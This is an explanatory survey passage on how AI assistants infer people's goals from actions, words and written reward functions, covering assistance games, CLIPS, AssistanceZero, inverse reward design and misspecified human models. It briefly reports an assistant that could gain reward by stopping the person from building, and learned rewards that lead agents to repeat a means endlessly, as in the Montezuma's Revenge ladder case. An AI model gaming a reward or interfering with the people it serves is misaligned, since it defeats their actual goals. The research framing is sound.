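In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) compared these two methods for an assistant called CLIPS, which updates its belief from a person's actions and words. They used 30 puzzles, in which a simulated person wants one of four gems behind locked doors and the assistant can fetch keys or open doors, and 25 household tasks such as laying a table.

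| | Averaging over goals | Following one sampled goal |
|---|---|---|
| Gems: share of chosen help that was right | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Gems: relative length of plan | 1.00 | 1.09 |
| Household: share of chosen help that was right | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Household: relative length of plan | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| Household: relative cost to the person | 1.00 | 1.33 |

One of the gem puzzles shows where the difference comes from. The person asks the assistant to open a red door, but there are two red doors. One leads to both the blue gem and the green gem. The other is a quicker way to the blue gem but puts the green one out of reach. The assistant thinks the person more likely wants the blue gem. With averaging, it opens the door that leads to both gems, but with sampling, it opens the other door 66% of the time. Sampling did better in one puzzle, where the assistant's belief was mistaken, because it sometimes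 led to the right action by luck while the averaging assistant confidently did the wrong thing.

Javdani and colleagues and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues both warn against letting the agent count its own actions as evidence when it updates its probabilities. A robot arm that moves toward a cup because the person probably wants it could treat that movement as a sign that the person wants the cup, and so become certain without new evidence. An assistant that has stood still so far might infer that the person must have a goal they need no help with. Both groups therefore update only on what the person does or says.

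### When the person responds to the agent

In these systems the person pursues a goal and the agent interprets what it sees. This interpretation resembles inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique that infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour. In that technique, the expert acts alone and does not try to help the learner.

In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which makes the person a second player. Researchers now usually call this model an assistance game. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, set it out as follows. There is a set of states, a set of actions for the human and another for the assistant, and a set of reward parameters θ that encode the possible goals. Chance picks a starting state and a θ, and only the human sees θ. At each step *t* both players act, the state changes, and both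 receive the same reward *R*(*s_t*, *a_t*ᴴ, *a_t*ᴿ; θ), where *a_t*ᴴ is the human's action and *a_t*ᴿ the assistant's. The two of them try to maximise

*J* = E[ Σ γ^(*t*−1) × *R*(*s_t*, *a_t*ᴴ, *a_t*ᴿ; θ) ],

where E means the expected value, the sum runs over all the steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less.

Because the describer and the robot share the payoff, the describer has a reason to be informative. Suppose the describer carries one box to the storage van before leaving. The robot could have moved the box with less trouble, but the act makes clear what the describer wants. If the robot assumes the describer knows it is watching, it can treat the act as a deliberate hint and give it more weight than if it assumed it was watching an expert work alone. The robot also acts while it learns, so its actions affect what the describer does next,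 and a mistake may prompt a correction.

If the designer fixes a model of how the human behaves, the game turns into a POMDP for the assistant alone, and the belief over goals contains everything in the past that matters for the choice. The POMDP can still be hard to solve, because a perfect plan has to cover every belief the agent might come to hold. With 10 possible observations at each step, ten steps allow 10 billion sequences. Fern and Tadepalli studied assistants that only suggest actions, which the person accepts or rejects. Javdani and colleagues report that even in this setting, finding the best action is PSPACE-complete. This means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and computer scientists generally believe that no fast method handles all such problems. The same work also shows that a simple greedy assistant has bounded regret. Hardness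 results like this one concern the worst case and the exact optimum, so approximations may still work well on the tasks people care about.

### A building assistant in Minecraft

Until recently, experiments with assistance games used about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person and an assistant build a house together in a small version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions with ten types of block. Only the person sees the plan of the house. Placing or breaking a block correctly earns both players 1 point, and doing so wrongly loses them 1. The houses come from an existing collection made by people, and the researchers set some aside for testing.

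Laidlaw and colleagues first trained an assistant with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. PPO easily learned to build a house when it could see the plan, but it learned to do almost nothing when the plan was hidden. They attribute this to noise in the reward. The score depends on the human's moves as well as the assistant's, and even a sensible guess about where a block belongs will sometimes lose a point. Early in training, the clearest pattern in the data is that placing and breaking blocks tends to lose points, so the assistant stops doing both. PPO also has to learn what the person is building and how to help at the same time, from the same noisy reward.

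Rewarding the assistant only for its own moves helped slightly. But Laidlaw and colleagues point out that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more reward by stopping the person from placing blocks so that it could place them itself.

The paper's method, AssistanceZero, separates prediction from action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go by searching through possible continuations. AlphaZero can search because it has the rules of the game and a way to determine who has won. The building assistant has neither the person's next move nor the score, so its neural network learns to predict both. The network gives a probability for each action the person might take next and, for each position in the grid, a probability for every type of block that might belong there. The block probabilities serve as a belief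 about which house the person wants. To choose a move, the program simulates one, samples a likely human response, averages the points over the possible houses, and repeats this many times. Each simulated response also changes the predicted house, so the search, unlike QMDP, can partly account for what the assistant will learn.

The table gives results with a simulated person, over 1,000 houses that the assistants had not seen in training.

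| Assistant | House completed | Blocks placed or broken by the person | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The results stayed the same when the search was switched off after training and the network chose moves directly. So the gain comes from what the network learned, not from extra computation during play.

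An assistant trained with a simulated person is limited by the quality of the simulation. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such simulations. Models that assume people maximise their reward built far too quickly, finishing about 96% of a house in five minutes, compared with 42% for real people. A model that imitated recordings of five people predicted individual moves well, but its small errors accumulated, and it finished only 71% after 20 minutes, compared with 95% for real people. A model that combined imitation with some planning closely matched people in both individual moves and overall progress. Working with this model, AssistanceZero reduced the simulated person's moves from 245 to 179, while an assistant trained to copy an expert human helper reduced them only to 241.

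Sixteen people then built a house alone, with the copying assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper, in varying order. They needed significantly fewer moves with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, against 1.7 for the copying assistant and 4.0 for the human. Participants were struck that when someone corrected it by breaking one or two misplaced blocks, it would break the other misplaced ones itself.

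That is good evidence that an agent can act usefully on a belief over an enormous number of goals, but the setting was favorable. Every possible goal is an arrangement of blocks, the assistant can learn from the training houses what people tend to build, and the exact score is available during training. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chat assistants in a similar way, with one language model playing the user and another judging whether the assistant completed the user's task. The judge would work from a written description of the task, so its verdict would itself be a proxy.

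### Guarantees, and what they assume

AssistanceZero comes with measurements but no proof that it plays well. Two papers from July 2026 offer proofs for narrower cases.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game of many short rounds. In each round, the human has a preference and takes an action, and the assistant responds after seeing only that action. The actions have no meaning agreed in advance, so the two must develop a code while also earning reward. With 20 preferences and 10 actions for each player, there are 10³⁰ possible codes, each matching preferences to human actions and human actions to responses.

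Both players have algorithms that run in reasonable time and provably bring the average reward per round, eventually, to at least 1 − 1/*e*, about 63%, of what the best fixed code would have earned. It is also proven that no fast algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless two classes of problem, RP and NP, are the same, which most computer scientists doubt. The 63% is a worst-case guarantee, and an ordinary game may go much better.

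The guarantee holds only if the lists of possible preferences and actions are finite and the sequence of preferences is fixed before play begins, so the assistant can't influence what the human wants later. The assistant must also see the reward after every round, which the storeroom robot doesn't. The most demanding condition is that the human must follow a prescribed learning algorithm. Each round, that algorithm works out a good code from all the earlier preferences, and it changes the code seldom enough for the assistant to keep up. The assistant can use any learning method that adapts quickly enough. This is reasonable for two cooperating programs, but Ananthakrishnan and colleagues don't claim that people behave this way, and it is hard to see why they would.

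In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) look for games in which one human action is enough to reveal the goal. In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. The person wants either a wide shape, which needs both remaining blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the robot starts with a 20% probability that the person wants the wide shape, and the person puts a block at the side. Someone who wants the wide shape would always do that, and someone working alone on the tall shape would do it half the time. Bayes' rule gives 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one third, so the robot still thinks the tall shape is more likely and puts its block on top. If the person had started on top, the robot would have been certain of the tall shape, so the person has no way to get the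 wide one. The same is true whenever the robot's starting probability for the wide shape is below one third.

A robot that expects the person to think ahead does better. Someone who wants the tall shape has a reason to start on top, because that makes the goal clear, while starting at the side could be misread. A block at the side therefore signals the wide shape, and the robot becomes certain of that goal after one move, whatever it believed at first. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning gives the best possible play when every goal has its own signal and the person loses nothing by sending it. The theorem doesn't cover the describer who carried a box to the van, who gave something up to send a signal, or games in which one action is the best signal for several goals.

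The proof also assumes perfectly rational players, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac check it by calculation, not with people. If the person doesn't think ahead, the cleverer robot can do worse than the simpler one. With the 20% starting belief, a person who wants the tall shape and begins at the side half the time will get the wrong shape half the time, so the cleverer robot errs in 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of games. The simpler robot errs in 20%. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that their robot leaves the person in control even if its model of the person is inaccurate. That is right in this example, but the person has to learn the signals to be able to get either shape.

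### Goals that are not on the list

Bayes' rule updates a goal's probability by multiplying it, so a goal that starts at zero stays at zero. Because the storeroom robot starts with charity at zero, it can never conclude that charity is the goal.

The robot may not even notice that something is wrong. Suppose the describer asks for the address of a charity shop, and the chance of that is 0.001 if they want the boxes stored and 0.0001 if they want them discarded. The robot starts with a probability of one third for storing. Multiplying each goal's starting probability by the chance of the question gives about 0.00033 for storing and 0.00007 for discarding, so the probability of storing rises to 83%. The robot has become more confident, although the question was very unlikely under both goals. The low total of the two products, 0.0004, is a sign of the problem, but the last step of Bayes' rule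 divides by that total, so the final probabilities don't show it.

An agent can track how probable its observations are under all its candidate goals combined. If that probability is very low, the list of candidates is probably incomplete, and the agent can do less or look for new ones. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac note that a robot that sees actions fitting none of its hypotheses would typically lose confidence and choose not to act. Once the household helper of Puig and colleagues has rejected all 20 of its guesses, it uses a neural network to generate 20 new ones that fit the current state of the room, which can include a goal missing from the first batch.

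The reply works only for goals the agent can represent. The network can combine familiar objects and places into new goals, but it cannot propose one that involves anything else. Similarly, the Minecraft assistant can represent any arrangement of its ten block types, but nothing else. A designer can add a catch-all candidate for "something I haven't thought of", but then has to specify what each action is worth under it, which is difficult for the same reason.

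Dropping unlikely goals to save time creates a milder form of the problem. When CLIPS chooses an action, it ignores any goal with a probability below 2%, though the goal stays in the belief and its probability can rise later. This is harmless in a gem puzzle, where a wrong guess wastes a few steps. But if a mistake could mean a loss of 1,000, a 1.9% chance of it would lower the expected value by 19, which outweighs everything in the storeroom table except the loss of 50.

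### People without a utility function

All these methods assume that one of the candidate utility functions is correct and that the agent doesn't know which. They don't allow for the possibility that the person has no utility function at all. Suppose the describer, offered two options at a time, prefers discarding to storing, storing to charity, and charity to discarding. No three numbers can represent these preferences, because the number for discarding would have to be both higher and lower than the number for charity. Adding more utility functions to the list doesn't help, since every one of them ranks the options consistently.

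The agent can also draw a misleading conclusion from a person whose preferences run in a circle. The usual models allow for random mistakes, so they assign some probability to any series of choices. If the describer makes each of the three circular choices equally often, the best fit gives all three outcomes the same value and treats the choices as random. The robot would conclude that the describer doesn't care what happens to the boxes, when they may care a lot about each choice.

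One reply is that an agent needs far less than a utility function for a whole person. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues model a goal as a set of acceptable end states, and Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that for a coding task it could be a set of tests the program must pass. Someone with circular preferences about their career can still want a particular bug fixed. This reply seems convincing for small jobs, but less so as the agent takes on more, because a long-running assistant has to trade off things the person may never have compared.

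Researchers can also drop the assumption that people choose rationally, as Laidlaw and colleagues partly did by basing their simulated builder on recordings of real players. But that only relaxes the assumption about how people pursue a goal, and the score still compares each block with a fixed plan. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let preferences change from round to round, but each round still has a definite preference. The trials with human players don't bear on the objection either, because the researchers told participants what to build or which household task to do.

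The storeroom robot may still have a good reason to store the boxes. If the describer has no settled ranking, storing the boxes lets the describer decide later whether to throw them out or give them away. This argument doesn't assume that the describer has a utility function to discover.

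## Working out what a description says about the goal

When the storeroom robot heard "clear out", its probability for discarding rose from 40% to two thirds. It rose because the robot assumed that people who want boxes discarded are three times as likely to use that phrase as people who want them stored. Assumptions like this form a model of the describer, P(description | true goal), which gives the chance of each description under each possible goal. If the robot had assumed that people who want boxes stored use the phrase more often, hearing it would have lowered the probability for discarding.

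### Literal and pragmatic readings

A robot that reads a description literally considers only which goals the words fit. "Clear out the storeroom" fits both goals, so the robot learns nothing from it and stays at 40%. A robot that reads pragmatically also considers why the describer chose this phrase over others, so it can count the absence of "pack up" or "move" as evidence for discarding.

Cognitive scientists model this reasoning with the Rational Speech Acts framework. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, illustrate it with Alice, who announces that she ate some of the cookies. Taken literally, that is true even if she ate all of them. Suppose the listener starts out undecided between the two possibilities. The framework then works in three steps:

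1. A literal listener who hears "some" gives each possibility 50%. One who hears "all" is certain that she ate them all.
2. Alice picks her words with a probability proportional to the literal listener's belief in the truth, raised to a power β. With β = 1, an Alice who ate everything says "some" with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 1), or one third. An Alice who left a few can only say "some".
3. A pragmatic listener applies Bayes' rule to this model of Alice. On hearing "some", he concludes with probability 1 / (1 + 1/3), or 75%, that she left a few.

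With β = 3, Alice chooses her words more carefully and the figure rises to 90%. The listener gains this extra information only by assuming that Alice knew the word "all" and would have used it.

### A written reward function as evidence

An engineer who writes a reward function is also choosing one description from many. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should read the reward function pragmatically. In the paper's example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tests her reward function on maps of grass and dirt, and it works. The robot then meets lava, which she never thought about and her function doesn't penalise.

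The designer would have had no reason to mention lava even if she dreaded it, so her silence doesn't show that she is indifferent to it. The robot should therefore treat her proxy reward function as a statement about good behaviour in the settings she had in mind. The central assumption is that the better the true quality of the behaviour a proxy produces in those settings, the more likely a designer is to write it.

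To turn this into a formula, let the reward for a route be a weighted sum of its features, such as the number of steps on grass. Write *v* for the weights the designer wrote, *w* for the true weights, and φ(*v*) for the average features of the routes a robot takes in the training environment when it follows *v*. Then

P(*v* | *w*) ∝ exp(β × *w* · φ(*v*)),

where *w* · φ(*v*) is the true value of the behaviour that *v* produces, and β says how good the designer is at her job. Bayes' rule turns this around:

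P(*w* | *v*) ∝ P(*w*) × exp(β × *w* · φ(*v*)) / Z(*w*).

Z(*w*) is the sum of exp(β × *w* · φ(*v*′)) over every proxy *v*′ the designer could have written. Without this term, reward functions that give everything a high score would look well supported whatever she wrote.

The training map has no lava, so no route on it crosses lava. The lava weight therefore drops out of both the exponential and Z(*w*), and the robot's belief about lava stays the same. Its belief about grass does change, because a proxy with a bad weight for grass would have produced bad routes in training.

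Z(*w*) is hard to compute because each proxy in the sum requires the robot to solve a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it in two ways. The first uses a random sample of proxies. In the second, they work out how the robot would behave in training under the written reward function, then run inverse reinforcement learning as if an expert had demonstrated that behaviour β times. The more the robot trusts the designer, the larger β is.

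"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method in a grid world called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test map was 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. In the simpler versions, the robot had either a separate indicator for each type of terrain or two sensors that agreed in training but disagreed about lava, which one read as grass and the other as the target. In the harder versions, the robot received 50 noisy measurements from each square, and nothing marked lava as a category. The proxy reward was +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass.

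The robot that inferred the true reward touched lava in substantially fewer runs than one that took the proxy literally, and it avoided lava reliably when it had clear terrain indicators. It also did well in a harder version where the designer had fitted her reward directly to the raw measurements. All the methods struggled when she had first built a classifier that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The classifier could label lava as the target before the robot calculated any reward.

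Uncertainty alone wouldn't have kept the robot out of the lava. Suppose it thinks that weights of −10, 0 and +10 for lava are equally likely. Their average is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward drives straight across, as the literal robot does. In the storeroom, averaging was enough because the robot knew that wrongly discarding an item is much worse than wrongly storing one. It has no such information about lava.

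Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore add risk-averse planning. The robot draws a set of candidate reward functions from its belief and chooses the route that scores best under the worst of them. Picking the worst candidate afresh at each step proved more robust than picking it once for the whole route, perhaps because each candidate then needs to give a low score to only one type of terrain. The method also needs a reference point, because adding 5 to every score under one candidate doesn't change which route scores best under it but can change which candidate counts as the worst. Measuring scores against typical behaviour in training worked best in their trials. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the aim more generally as choosing actions whose reward varies little across the candidates.

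This caution would also make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out. The storeroom table shows the same problem. At 99% confidence that the describer wants the boxes gone, discarding them is worth 9.4 on average and storing them is worth 6.04. A worst-case planner still stores the boxes as long as its sample contains the other goal, because it compares the worst outcome of discarding (−50) with the worst outcome of storing (+6), regardless of how unlikely the −50 is.

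Inverse reward design also requires the robot to know which environment the designer had in mind, and the candidate rewards it considers must include one close to the true reward. The Lavaland tests involved no human designers; the researchers chose the proxy rewards themselves, sometimes at random. The tests therefore show that the inference works when designers make the kinds of mistakes the model assumes, but not whether real designers make them.

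### Instructions, or reasons for them

A describer can tell a robot what to do or what matters. Sumers and colleagues compare these in a mushroom-picking game. The nine mushrooms combine three colours with three patterns, and each patch offers three of the nine. An instruction names one of the nine mushrooms to take. A description in their narrower sense, called a feature description here, gives the value of one feature, such as "spots are worth +1".

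Suppose a guide says "take the spotted red one" because it is the best mushroom in the current patch. A random later patch has only a one-in-three chance of containing that mushroom, and when it doesn't, a literal listener has to guess. If the guide instead says that green is worth +2, the listener can usually use that information later, since about 76% of patches contain a green mushroom. But it may not be enough to determine the best choice in the current patch.

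Which kind of statement is better therefore depends on how long the listener will act alone. Sumers and colleagues represent this by a horizon *H*, the number of choices the listener makes after hearing one statement. The value of the statement to the speaker is

(1/*H*) × (reward in the present patch) + (1 − 1/*H*) × (average reward in future patches).

At *H* = 1 only the present patch matters, and an instruction earns the highest possible average, 1.75. As *H* grows, the speaker does better with feature descriptions, and eventually describes features that the present patch doesn't contain. The same applies to the storeroom. "Put those boxes in the van" is enough if the robot has one room to empty and the describer is standing beside it. A robot that will work through a whole building alone would learn more from "I need anything with a date on it".

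A pragmatic listener can also use the form of a statement as evidence. An instruction suggests the speaker was thinking of the present patch, so the listener shouldn't generalise far from it, while a feature description suggests the speaker meant it to apply more widely. The most flexible listener in the study infers the speaker's horizon together with the reward function.

Sumers and colleagues asked people to advise tourists who would visit one visible patch and then zero, one or three unknown ones. After excluding those who failed the checks, they had 2,772 statements from 99 people. Nearly everyone mixed the two forms, preferring instructions when the tourist had one patch to visit and feature descriptions otherwise. The researchers then measured how well different simulated listeners would do in future patches:

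| Listener | Average reward in future patches |
|---|---|
| Literal | 0.79 |
| Pragmatic, with a fixed guess at the horizon | 0.83 and 0.91 |
| Pragmatic, told the horizon | 0.93 |
| Pragmatic, infers the horizon | 0.94 |

Oddly, the listener did slightly better when it inferred the horizon than when it knew it. The difference was statistically significant, and Sumers and colleagues attribute it to people not following the theory exactly even when the experiment fixed the horizon. Most of the gain from pragmatic reading came from instructions, from which a literal listener cannot generalise. Inferring the horizon also helped agents that went on to learn by trial and error. After 25 choices, an agent without advice had lost 12.14 points compared with perfect play, an agent that took its advice literally had lost 10.23, and one that inferred the horizon had lost 9.55.

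Participants were also more honest than the model predicted. A speaker who cares only about the listener's choices should exaggerate when that steers the listener better, for instance by saying spots are worth +2 when they are worth +1. But people regularly chose the true statement even though it earned less. Their honesty gives listeners more information, but it also shows that a sensible model of describers can be wrong.

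### Combining what people say with what they do

Fixed menus and one-step choices leave out much of ordinary instruction, where people rely on what they are doing to make their words clear. The assistant CLIPS, whose choice of actions the previous section described, uses both words and actions as evidence. In the storeroom, the phrase "clear out" makes discarding more likely, but seeing the describer write a date on a box makes storing more likely. If the phrase and the action are independent given the goal, multiplying the goal's prior probability by the probabilities of the phrase and the action gives 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.024 for discarding and 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.096 for storing. The probability of storing is then 80%, compared with one third from the words alone and 92% from the action alone.

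The hard part is to calculate the chance of a free-form sentence under each goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do this by assuming that the person plans for both of them and then says aloud a small part of the plan. For each candidate goal, CLIPS:

1. works out a joint plan, in which the person tends to choose efficient actions but sometimes makes mistakes;
2. looks ahead along the plan and picks out the notable actions, such as unlocking a door or handing over a key;
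3. forms short commands from subsets of those actions;
4. uses a language model to estimate how probable the person's actual sentence is as a wording of each command.

CLIPS adds up the probabilities from the last step over all the commands, multiplies the total by the probability of the person's own actions under the same plan, and uses the result to update its belief. The language model only scores wordings, while the planner handles doors, keys and distances.

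This lets CLIPS fill in what the speaker left out. In one puzzle, the person asks for a red key when three are available, and the assistant works out which one leads to the gem the person seems to be heading for. In another, the person asks for one red key but needs two, and the assistant fetches both. In a simulated home, the person sets out three plates and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The person doesn't say how many, but the plates imply three of each.

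Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared CLIPS with versions that used only words or only actions, and with a literal assistant that interpreted the command without considering the person's goal. On the gem puzzles, they also tested GPT-4V, an early language model that accepted images, and asked 100 people to judge 15 puzzles each.

| | Gems: probability given to the true goal | Gems: share of chosen help that was right | Household: probability given to the true goal | Household: share of chosen help that was right |
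|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| Literal assistant (the better version, for gems) | – | 0.65 | – | 0.64 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | – | – |
| Human raters | 0.67 | 0.83 | – | – |

A perfect score for the true goal was impossible because some puzzles gave too little information to identify it. The alternatives to CLIPS that the researchers ran to completion needed plans 1.26 to 1.68 times as long. CLIPS's estimates of how likely each goal was had a correlation of 0.93 with the average human rating. GPT-4V did poorly, but it is a 2023 model and was tested without worked examples, so its result is weak evidence of how newer models would do on the same puzzles.

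The test problems suit the method because they have few possible goals, either four gems or between 6 and 12 household tasks, and CLIPS checks every one. The researchers wrote the instructions themselves, though they based the situations on exploratory studies of how people talk. CLIPS also assumes that the assistant can carry out the joint plan the person has in mind.

### Descriptions based on mistaken beliefs about the agent

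People who describe a goal to an agent are often wrong about what the agent can do. *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The user wants good tea leaves, which are on a high shelf, but forgets to say so, and the robot would use the poor leaves within reach. The user does give the robot a plan: fetch the ladder, climb it, take the good leaves and make the tea. But the user doesn't know that the robot can't climb ladders.

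The robot can't carry out the plan, but it can use the plan to learn about the goal. It can simulate the plan in the world as the user imagines it, where robots climb ladders, and look at the state the user expected at the end. That state includes tea made with good leaves and a ladder beside the cupboard. If the plan would achieve what the user wants, the true goal must be among these facts. The robot can then look for its own way to bring about the ones that matter.

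Formally, a goal specification is misaligned if the robot can satisfy it without achieving the true goal. Whether a description is adequate therefore depends on what the robot can do. "Make me some tea" is adequate for a robot that can only reach the good leaves. Someone directing a robot in a storeroom might say "stack the boxes by the lift" because they believe the robot can't use the lift. If it can, the instruction is better evidence of what they believe about the robot than of where the boxes should go.

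To estimate which facts the user cares about, Mechergui and Sreedharan ask which ones would make the user's plan sensible. Going to fetch a ladder is a waste of effort if any tea will do. It is efficient if the tea must be good. A fact *f* is therefore more probable as part of the goal when the best plan that includes it costs about as much as the plan the user gave:

P(*f* is part of the goal) ∝ exp(−β × |cost of the user's plan − cost of the best plan that achieves *f*|).

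Here the robot computes both costs using the user's model of the robot. The plan would make just as much sense if the user wanted the ladder moved as if they wanted good leaves, so the robot may still have to ask about particular facts. Asking the user whether the original request was complete would not help, because they can't imagine making tea without water and so would never think to mention it.

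If the robot can achieve everything in the expected end state, it doesn't need to ask questions, since the result must include the true goal. This happened in 13 of the 25 standard planning problems that Mechergui and Sreedharan tried. In the others, the reduction in questions varied. The robot asked about 29 questions on average instead of 55 in one planetary rover problem, and 6.4 instead of 7 in one problem with stacked blocks.

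No users took part. The researchers created the mistaken beliefs by deleting random rules from each problem, and they gave the robot an exact copy of the result. This is a strong assumption, because a person who can't say what they want is unlikely to give a complete account of what they think the robot can do. A robot that had to guess the user's beliefs could guess wrong and infer the wrong goal, even if it simulated the right plan.

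### When the model of the describer is wrong

All the methods above are vulnerable to this mismatch, since each relies on some P(description | true goal). Hadfield-Menell considers a robot helping a person who is still learning which of several options gives the highest reward, and shows that the two can learn as fast as possible if the person uses choices purely to encode what they have learned. If the robot decodes those choices by a different rule, performance can be arbitrarily poor.

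The storeroom robot can make a similar mistake. Suppose the describer says "clear out" for every kind of tidying, so the phrase carries no information and the probability that they want the boxes discarded should stay at 40%. The robot, however, assumes that someone who wants the boxes gone is three times as likely to use the phrase as someone who doesn't, and it treats each repetition as new evidence. If the describer says it three times, the robot's odds in favour of discarding rise from 2:3 to 18:1, or about 95%. That is above the 93.75% threshold, so the robot throws the boxes out. Under the correct belief, discarding is worth −26 on average and storing is worth 8.4.

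The robot can protect itself by being unsure about the describer as well as the goal. Suppose it gives equal probability to a careful describer, who chooses words as previously assumed, and a careless one, who always says "clear out". Three repetitions have a probability of 0.5 × 0.6³ + 0.5 = 0.608 under discarding and 0.5 × 0.2³ + 0.5 = 0.504 under storing. The robot infers from the repetition that the describer is probably careless. It ends up giving discarding a probability of 45% and keeps the boxes. The listener that inferred the speaker's horizon in the mushroom game protects itself in the same way.

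This works only if the robot's list includes something like the real describer. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on inverse reinforcement learning, describe several ways the list can fall short. If a person walks to a café and finds it closed, a learner that assumes people know everything relevant concludes that the person wanted a walk. Someone who keeps forgetting a password appears to want to reset it repeatedly. And if the learner wrongly assumes a person could have done something, it may infer that they were keen to avoid it.

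Steinhardt and Evans give a numerical example of procrastination. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task she cares about, and she does it on the last day. A fully rational person would either do it on the first day or never do it. A learner that assumes Alice is rational apart from random mistakes becomes very confident after six days that the task isn't worth the effort to her. When she does it, the learner's estimate jumps back close to where it began, because the learner now attributes all her behaviour to random mistakes. A learner that also allows for the possibility that she gives too much weight to the present never becomes confident that she doesn't care about the task.

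More data may not reveal such an error. If someone spends 99 days on dull work to reach an important goal on the hundredth, a learner that thinks the person enjoys dull work predicts their actions correctly 99% of the time. A learner that understands the goal but makes small mistakes about how the work leads to it could predict less accurately. Training that rewards correct predictions would then favour the learner that is wrong about what the person values.

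*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies the confusion between what people want for its own sake and what they want as a means to something else. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may like vegetables, or she may dislike them but want to be healthy. An assistant should serve more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

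Marklund and colleagues show that the mistake can be disastrous, though it can seem harmless because rewarding useful steps ought to encourage a robot to take them. Their example has three states, and I will retell it as deliveries from the storeroom.

Packing a load scores -1 point, delivering it scores +20, and the next load then takes 15 steps on average to arrive. A robot that packs and delivers each load earns 19 points every 17 steps, or about 1.1 per step. Now suppose the describer's enthusiasm for packing leads the robot to score packing itself at +2. By that scoring, the robot gets 2 points per step if it keeps repacking the same load, but only 22 points every 17 steps, or about 1.3 per step, if it delivers. So it never delivers anything, and the describer loses 1 point per step, the worst possible result.

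The error does this much damage because the robot can reach the valued end only rarely but can repeat the means as often as it chooses. Marklund and colleagues prove that, in their example, even slight confusion between the two is enough to cause such damage if the final reward is large and the wait for it is long.

They also show how a common training method produces the confusion. People compare short clips of behaviour, and the learner assumes that they judge each clip only by the rewards within it. If people also consider where a clip is heading, the learner credits the present state with rewards that are expected later. With unlimited data from one-step clips that connect all the states, the learned reward differs from the long-term value of each state only by a constant. More data of the same kind makes the learner more confident in the wrong function and does not correct it.

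In one real case, an agent trained on a learned reward in the video game Montezuma's Revenge climbed to the top rung of a ladder and stayed there. The ladder leads to a key that the player needs, so human judges had good reason to favour clips of climbing. The theorem about slight confusion covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect learned rewards in practice to mix means and ends less neatly than their definition requires.

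### Developers' rules for reading instructions

OpenAI publishes a document, the Model Spec, on how its models should behave. Under the 2025 versions, a model should consider the intent and context behind an instruction as well as its wording. It can think about a user's longer-term aims, but it should not act on goals that the instructions neither state nor imply. If a user is having trouble with a colleague, for example, the model may offer advice but must not contact the colleague on its own initiative. For longer tasks, OpenAI adds an agreed scope, which covers the sub-goals a model may pursue, the side effects it may cause and when it must check with someone.

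In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic similarly asks Claude to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to consider the aim behind a request and the unstated standards an answer should meet. A user who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several options, while one who asks Claude to make an essay flow better probably doesn't want its argument changed. Someone who asks Claude to fix one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs but need not fix them.

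Both companies let a model infer more than it may act on. Under such rules, a storeroom robot could conclude that the describer would like the shelves repaired, and mention it, but it would not start repairing them. But the rules are themselves descriptions, and training may not produce a model that follows them.

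## Deciding whether to ask, wait or act

After hearing "clear out", the storeroom robot believes there is a two-thirds probability that the describer wants the boxes discarded. If it acts on that belief, its best option is to store them, with an expected value of 7.33. It could instead phone the describer and ask, or leave the boxes where they are until the describer comes back.

### What an answer is worth

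The value of information is how much better an agent expects to do if it learns something before acting. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Dennis Lindley in 1956 and Ronald Howard in 1966. To calculate it, the robot works out what it would do after each possible answer, averages the results by how likely each answer is, and subtracts what it expects to get without asking. If the describer always answers truthfully, the robot will get 10 whatever the answer, so asking is worth 10 − 7.33 = 2.67. The robot should phone if making the call reduces its result by less than that.

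All of this gain comes from the answer "throw them out", which the robot expects with probability two thirds and which gets it 10 instead of 6. If the describer says "keep them", the robot stores the boxes, as it would have done without asking. A question is worth something only if at least one answer would change what the agent does. Asking how many boxes there are might remove a lot of uncertainty and still be worth nothing, because the robot might do the same thing whatever the number.

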